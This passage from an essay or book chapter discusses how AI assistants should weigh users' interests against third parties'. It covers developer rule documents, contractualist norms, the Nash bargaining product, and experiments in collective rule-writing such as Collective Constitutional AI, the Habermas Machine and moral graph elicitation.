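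Korinek and Balwit's *Aligned with Whom?* (2022) would call these assistants directly aligned, because they pursue their operators' goals, but not socially aligned, because they ignore their effects on everybody else. In one of the paper's examples, a man builds a recommendation system to keep people on a social network, learns that it is polarising them politically, and leaves it running because it does what he wants. Better engineering can make the system follow his wishes more closely, but other people have to give him a reason to change it, through norms, laws or markets.

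Aguirre and colleagues reply to Russell that a truly loyal assistant would respect its user's values, and that most users would be appalled to learn they had delayed a plane. They suggest that users could set how much weight others get, above a required minimum, and that more advanced assistants could learn this weight from how the user treats people. When a request seems to go against the user's morals, the assistant could ask them to reconsider. This would help decent people behave as they mean to, but Aguirre and colleagues admit that it wouldn't restrain users who don't care whom they hurt. Protecting others from those users would depend on the required minimum and on whoever sets it.

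### Requests about other people

If each person has their own assistant, external preferences can't distort a combined total, because there isn't one. But people still have those preferences and will express them as instructions. A mother asks her assistant to order shoes for her son, and then to read his messages. Prude asks his assistant to nag Lewd into cancelling the drama series. A man who envies his neighbour's new extension asks his assistant to write twelve letters objecting to it, each under a different name.

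When people tell their own assistants to help those they love, they can recreate the unequal weights that affection produced in the sum, even though nobody has added up any preferences. A boy with two parents and four grandparents may have six assistants looking for a good school for him, while a boy in a children's home has whatever time his guardian's assistant can spare.

Hostility is easier to handle when a system responds to individual instructions than when it adds up everyone's preferences. Russell's proposal to give malice no weight required a machine to tell spite from a legitimate grievance, but an assistant can often judge the request instead of the motive. It could help the envious man write one truthful objection under his own name, whatever his reasons, and refuse to invent the other eleven people. The same rule would let the underpaid hospital porter complain about her employer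 without first proving she isn't merely resentful. Judging the request alone isn't always enough, though. Someone who asks for a woman's home address may be her florist or a violent former husband, so the assistant has to consider who is likely to be asking.

### What developers tell their assistants to do

Companies that sell assistants have had to write down how far the assistants serve the user. OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, ranks instructions by their source. OpenAI's rules override those of a business that builds a product on the model, and the business's rules override the user's. Within these limits, the model works for the user. The 2025 versions also addressed the Somalia problem by allowing the model to consider humanity's benefit when interpreting its rules, but barring it from acting directly for humanity's benefit unless somebody instructed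 it to.

The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models leaves more to judgement. It compares Claude to a contractor who builds what clients want but doesn't violate the safety codes that protect other people. When a request might hurt a third party, Claude should consider factors such as how likely, severe and reversible the harm is, and how many people it would affect. If Claude negotiates for a user, it should be honest and considerate towards the other side without representing their interests. A few prohibitions have no exceptions, including one on helping to make weapons capable of mass casualties. These prohibitions limit Claude's own actions and don't require it to stop others from making such weapons.

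Both companies treat causing harm differently from failing to help, as the formula for Robbie did. But weighing the user's benefit against a third party's risk is still an interpersonal comparison, even if nobody attaches a number to it. The third party is usually absent from the conversation and had no say in the rules.

### Standards that people could accept

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose to align each AI system with standards for its role, which everyone with a stake in the system would negotiate and agree on. They call this approach *contractualist*, after the family of moral theories that base right and wrong on what people could agree to. Self-driving cars would follow the rules of the road. A general assistant would follow an ideal of good assistance. It would admit uncertainty about what its user wants, leave hard personal choices to the user, and respect other people's interests.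 It might try to dissuade a user who wanted to hurt someone out of anger, and it might refuse a direct request to cause harm.

Agreed standards can differ from what most people would enjoy. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that copyright holders might have a veto even if most users would like a model that writes copyrighted stories. When raters judge whether an answer is harmful, a company might rely on those the harm would affect most, or even on whoever objects most strongly. These people may have a special claim to protection or know more about the harm.

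The practical case for this proposal starts with how hard it would be to maximise everyone's preferences. A machine would have to infer them all and then plan production for the whole world, which economists of the Austrian school have long considered beyond any central planner. A system that follows norms needs to learn only a limited set of constraints. An assistant that books appointments at a clinic could follow a rule that urgent cases go first, without knowing how badly each of thirty patients wants to be seen. Ordinary people can also debate such a rule more easily than the details of a model's training. These points count against a single planner, but they don't show that the sum of preferences is the wrong standard, because a utilitarian could support the clinic's rule on the grounds that it produces the highest total.

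Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also argue that impartially benevolent AI is politically unrealistic. Every developer with a real chance of building it answers to investors, customers or a government, none of whom want it to treat all of humanity alike. Anyone who did build it would hold enormous power and might well use that power to impose their own values. Shared norms require less benevolence, because a self-interested company can gain from following them if its competitors do too. But this reasoning applies to companies that can hurt one another, and it gives them less reason to make concessions to people who can't hurt them.

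The moral argument is that people will probably never share one scale for ranking all consequences, but may still be able to justify particular rules to one another. Such rules protect individuals in a way that adding up preferences can't. If enough onlookers each gain a little from one person's humiliation, the sum favours it, whereas a contractualist asks whether the victim could reasonably reject a rule that permits it. Russell seems to recognise the problem. He told Gardels that if someone's religion requires killing you, your right to life should win "every time", and concluded that there must be an upper limit on the weight of religious belief. But, as with malice, enough believers could still outweigh you even if each one's weight is limited, whereas a rule against the killing protects you however many there are.

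### Multiplying gains instead of adding them

Predicting what people would agree to requires knowing what happens if they don't agree. The *Nash product*, named after the mathematician John Nash, is the product of each person's gain over that fallback, and the predicted agreement is the option with the highest product. Suppose Alice and Bob buy a household robot together and must choose between two weekly plans. If they can't agree, they return it and both get 0.

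| Plan | Alice's gain | Bob's gain | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly Alice's garden | 10 | 1 | 11 | 10 |
| Shared chores | 5 | 4 | 9 | 20 |

The garden has the higher sum, and the shared chores have the higher product. Comparing products doesn't require a common unit. If we multiply all of Bob's numbers by ten, the sums become 20 for the garden and 45 for the shared chores, so the shared chores now have the higher sum. The products become 100 and 200, so the shared chores still have the higher product. A designer who uses the product therefore doesn't have to decide whose preferences are stronger.

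The fallback matters instead. Suppose Alice's sister would lend her a robot worth 4 to her if the talks failed. Alice's gains fall to 6 and 1, the products become 6 × 1 = 6 and 1 × 4 = 4, and the garden wins. Neither Alice nor Bob values either plan any differently from before. With money the effect is easy to calculate. If they are dividing $100, each cares only about their own dollars, and they would have fallbacks of a and b dollars without a deal, the product is highest when Alice gets

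(100 + a − b) / 2.

If neither has a fallback, she gets $50. If her fallback is $60 and Bob's is $0, she gets $80. If she could also threaten to make Bob lose $40 should the talks fail, his fallback would be −$40 and she would get the whole $100.

Bargaining therefore gives more influence to those with more bargaining power, whereas the sum gave it to those with stronger preferences, and this doesn't seem fairer. A company that can move its data centres abroad would gain influence over the rules, as Alice did when she could borrow a robot. Infants, animals and future people can't walk away from a negotiation or threaten anyone, so they depend on others to speak for them.

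Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recognize that a deal can benefit everybody and still be unfair. They mention one solution, requiring a fair starting position, which in this example would mean ignoring Alice's sister and her threat. They lean towards a stricter test, drawn from the philosophers John Rawls and T. M. Scanlon, which requires giving each person a justification that nobody could reasonably reject. Bob could reasonably reject a plan that rests on a threat. This test protects weak parties far better than bargaining does, but somebody has to judge which objections are reasonable, and people with different moral views will judge differently.

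### Do people prefer the sum or the product?

In *Intuitions of Compromise*, Moore, Choi and Levine (2024) tested which rule matches people's judgements. They asked American adults to imagine that a local health department wanted their views on three proposals, each affecting three groups of equal size, and to pick the "best compromise". The proposals changed waiting times, travel times, lengths of life or the cost of a medical visit. In one scenario, a proposal saved two groups $101 a visit and the third group $1, while another saved every group $51. Adding the savings favours the first proposal (203 against 153), but multiplying them favours the second (132,651 against 10,201).

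Each of the four conditions had 102 participants and differed in whether people saw charts and what kind. When the two rules disagreed, the option selected by the product rule was the most popular in every condition.

| | Chose the product's option | Chose the sum's option | Found the option both rules favour, where they agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| No charts | 54% | 17% | 42% |
| With charts | 67–76% | 11–18% | 64–76% |

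Guessing would give 33% in each column. Participants preferred the product even when the only chart showed the sum as an area. Without charts, they were barely better than chance at finding the option that both rules favour, so the results with charts are more informative. Participants also preferred the product's choice to the choices made by a rule based only on the worst-off group and by a sum with a penalty for inequality.

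Moore and colleagues' study shows that people don't simply add up dollars, days or years, but it doesn't establish their conclusion that people have contractualist intuitions about compromise. As they note, maximising a product is mathematically the same as maximising a sum of logarithms. A participant who thought that the first $50 off a medical bill helps a family more than the second $50 could add up the benefits, as a utilitarian would, and still pick $51 for everyone. To separate the two theories, an experimenter could change each group's fallback while keeping the final outcomes the same. That should affect the choices of people who think in terms of bargaining, but not of those who add up how well off everyone ends up.

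Moore and colleagues gave the same scenarios to language models of the time. When the rules disagreed, GPT-4 favoured the product even more than people did. But when the rules agreed, in the main set of scenarios, GPT-4 did better than chance only if the prompt explained how to calculate the product, so something other than either rule must have influenced its choices. GPT-4 is long out of date, so this result is weak evidence about current models.

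The choice of rule may also matter less often than the theory suggests. When Moore and colleagues applied both rules to existing collections of moral questions, the rules disagreed in 89 of 12,600 dilemmas about self-driving cars and in 1,521 of 98,694 cases from a project on conflicting values. But these figures depend heavily on how one turns the cases into numbers, and even 1% of a widely used system's decisions could be a great many.

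### Choosing rules is also a form of aggregation

Halpern and colleagues point out in a note that a list of principles for training a model is itself made by combining people's preferences, and that someone still has to resolve conflicts between the principles. For example, a standing rule for questions about assisted dying could be to take a side, give both sides or decline to answer, and the majority preferences of Joan, Omar and Ruth among those rules would form the same circle.

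Requiring everybody's consent is also a way of aggregating preferences. It keeps the present rule unless everyone accepts a change, which gives each person a veto and favours whoever likes the present rule. If the chatbot already gives both sides, Omar can block any change for as long as he likes.

Agreeing on rules is useful when people disagree less about the rules than about the outcomes. Thirty patients who all want tomorrow's appointment may agree that urgent cases go first, because none of them knows who will be sickest next month. Authors and readers are less likely to agree about copyright, since each knows whether a rule would help or hurt them.

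Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give several answers to the worry that people won't agree. A system could follow the rules that people would hypothetically accept, so that they don't have to negotiate every detail. But someone then has to predict what they would accept, and two forecasters may disagree about this, just as two observers could disagree about Ron's informed preferences. Where a system hardly affects outsiders, people can use different systems. That works for the style of a poem, and would even let Joan, Omar and Ruth each have the chatbot they want, as long as none of them minds what the others read, but it doesn't work for the clinic's appointments. Where disagreement is dangerous, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues hope that the parties will at least agree on minimal safety standards.

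They also argue, surely rightly, that people will find it easier to agree on norms than on how to rank every possible consequence. People can support a rule against reading other adults' messages for different reasons, without deciding how one person's curiosity compares with another's embarrassment. But such rules leave many choices open, and the system needs some other way to make them.

### Experiments in writing rules together

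In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, recruited about 1,000 American adults to help write a model's principles (*Collective Constitutional AI*, 2024). The participants used Polis, an online platform, to vote on short statements about how a chatbot should behave and to add their own. They cast about 38,000 votes. Anthropic turned the widely supported statements into principles and trained a model on them. This model was about as capable as one trained on the company's own principles, and showed less social bias on a standard test.

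Most statements had broad support, but the procedure also selected for agreement. Polis sorted the voters into two groups with different opinions, and its measure of consensus multiplies the two groups' levels of agreement. If 95% of one group and 40% of the other support a statement, it scores 0.38. A statement with 65% support in both groups scores 0.42 and ranks higher, although its average support is lower. This is the Nash product again, with vote shares in place of gains. One proposal from participants was that the AI should put the common good before individual rights, and another was that it should put individual liberty before collective welfare. Neither reached the final list, so the public's principles gave the model no guidance on that conflict.

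Even an agreed list needs a way to combine its principles. In this kind of training, a model usually compares two answers using one principle drawn at random, much as random dictatorship draws one person to decide for everyone. An idea repeated in several similar principles therefore has more influence. *Collective Constitutional AI* reprints Anthropic's principles, several of which are slightly different wordings of a request for the less harmful answer, and two of which are questions about which answer is less risky for humanity.

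Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, which Tessler, Bakker and colleagues presented in *Science* in 2024, was designed to find agreement within small groups in Britain. Members wrote down their opinions on a political question, and a language model drafted several group statements. Another model predicted how each member would rank the drafts, and a voting rule combined the predicted rankings to choose one. The members then criticised the chosen draft, and the system wrote a new version. More than 5,000 people took part across the experiments, and they preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. Some of this success comes from selection, since the system chose drafts based on predicted rankings. Members' positions also moved closer together, which selection alone can't explain, but either a persuasive statement or a representative one could have had that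 effect.

In August 2025, OpenAI reported a survey in which more than 1,000 people from around the world ranked possible answers to contested questions. The company compared their rankings with those implied by its Model Spec, found that they mostly agreed, and revised some passages where they didn't. The survey measured agreement with existing rules. Participants had some influence over those rules but no veto, because OpenAI decided which disagreements to act on.

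### Thick models of value

People can agree on a written principle and disagree about what it requires, as the raters did over harmful answers on drug doses. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a student who asks for the answers to a take-home exam. An assistant told to be helpful could supply them so that the student passes, refuse so that the student learns, or explain the concepts without giving the answers. Some principles are even vaguer, such as "The AI should be fun", which came from the public in Anthropic's experiment. People also offer slogans such as "Family Values", which may signal political allegiance or express a considered view about raising children.

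Edelman and colleagues think preferences are no better, because a ranking such as the mother's choice of shoes over a coat leaves out the reasons for it. They propose *thick models of value*, which would record what a value is for, how it relates to other values, and what would count as an improvement on it. They compare such a model to a grammar, which restricts the form of a sentence but not what people use it to say. A user who asks for help with their health might want vitality and joy, and an assistant that understood this wouldn't plan their life around living as long as possible.

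The best-developed example is Moral Graph Elicitation, a method by Klingefjord and colleagues. A language model interviews people about a difficult case, such as how ChatGPT should advise a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. It asks what a good adviser would pay attention to, rather than whether she should have the abortion. People then judge which of the resulting values are wiser in that situation. In a 2024 trial with 500 Americans, 89% felt the process represented them well, and 89% thought the outcome was fair even if other participants didn't judge their value the wisest.

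These figures are impressive for such a divisive subject, but they are partly a result of the format. People who disagree completely about abortion can agree that an adviser should be kind and help the girl think clearly. Someone who believes abortion is murder may feel that the interview has left out the most important thing, and that kindness requires the adviser to tell the girl that it is murder. The method finds real agreement about how to talk to her, which may be all a chatbot needs, but it wouldn't help a legislature decide whether abortion should be legal.

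Edelman and colleagues criticise laundering preferences because it brings in moral judgements from outside. Their own method does this too, since somebody must decide what counts as a value. One version they discuss would exclude "acquiring wealth" because it is only a means to other ends, which a woman who has escaped poverty might dispute. They acknowledge relying on such judgements and say the approach is still mostly theoretical, with few working examples. People would have to agree on the grammar before they could use it to negotiate anything else.
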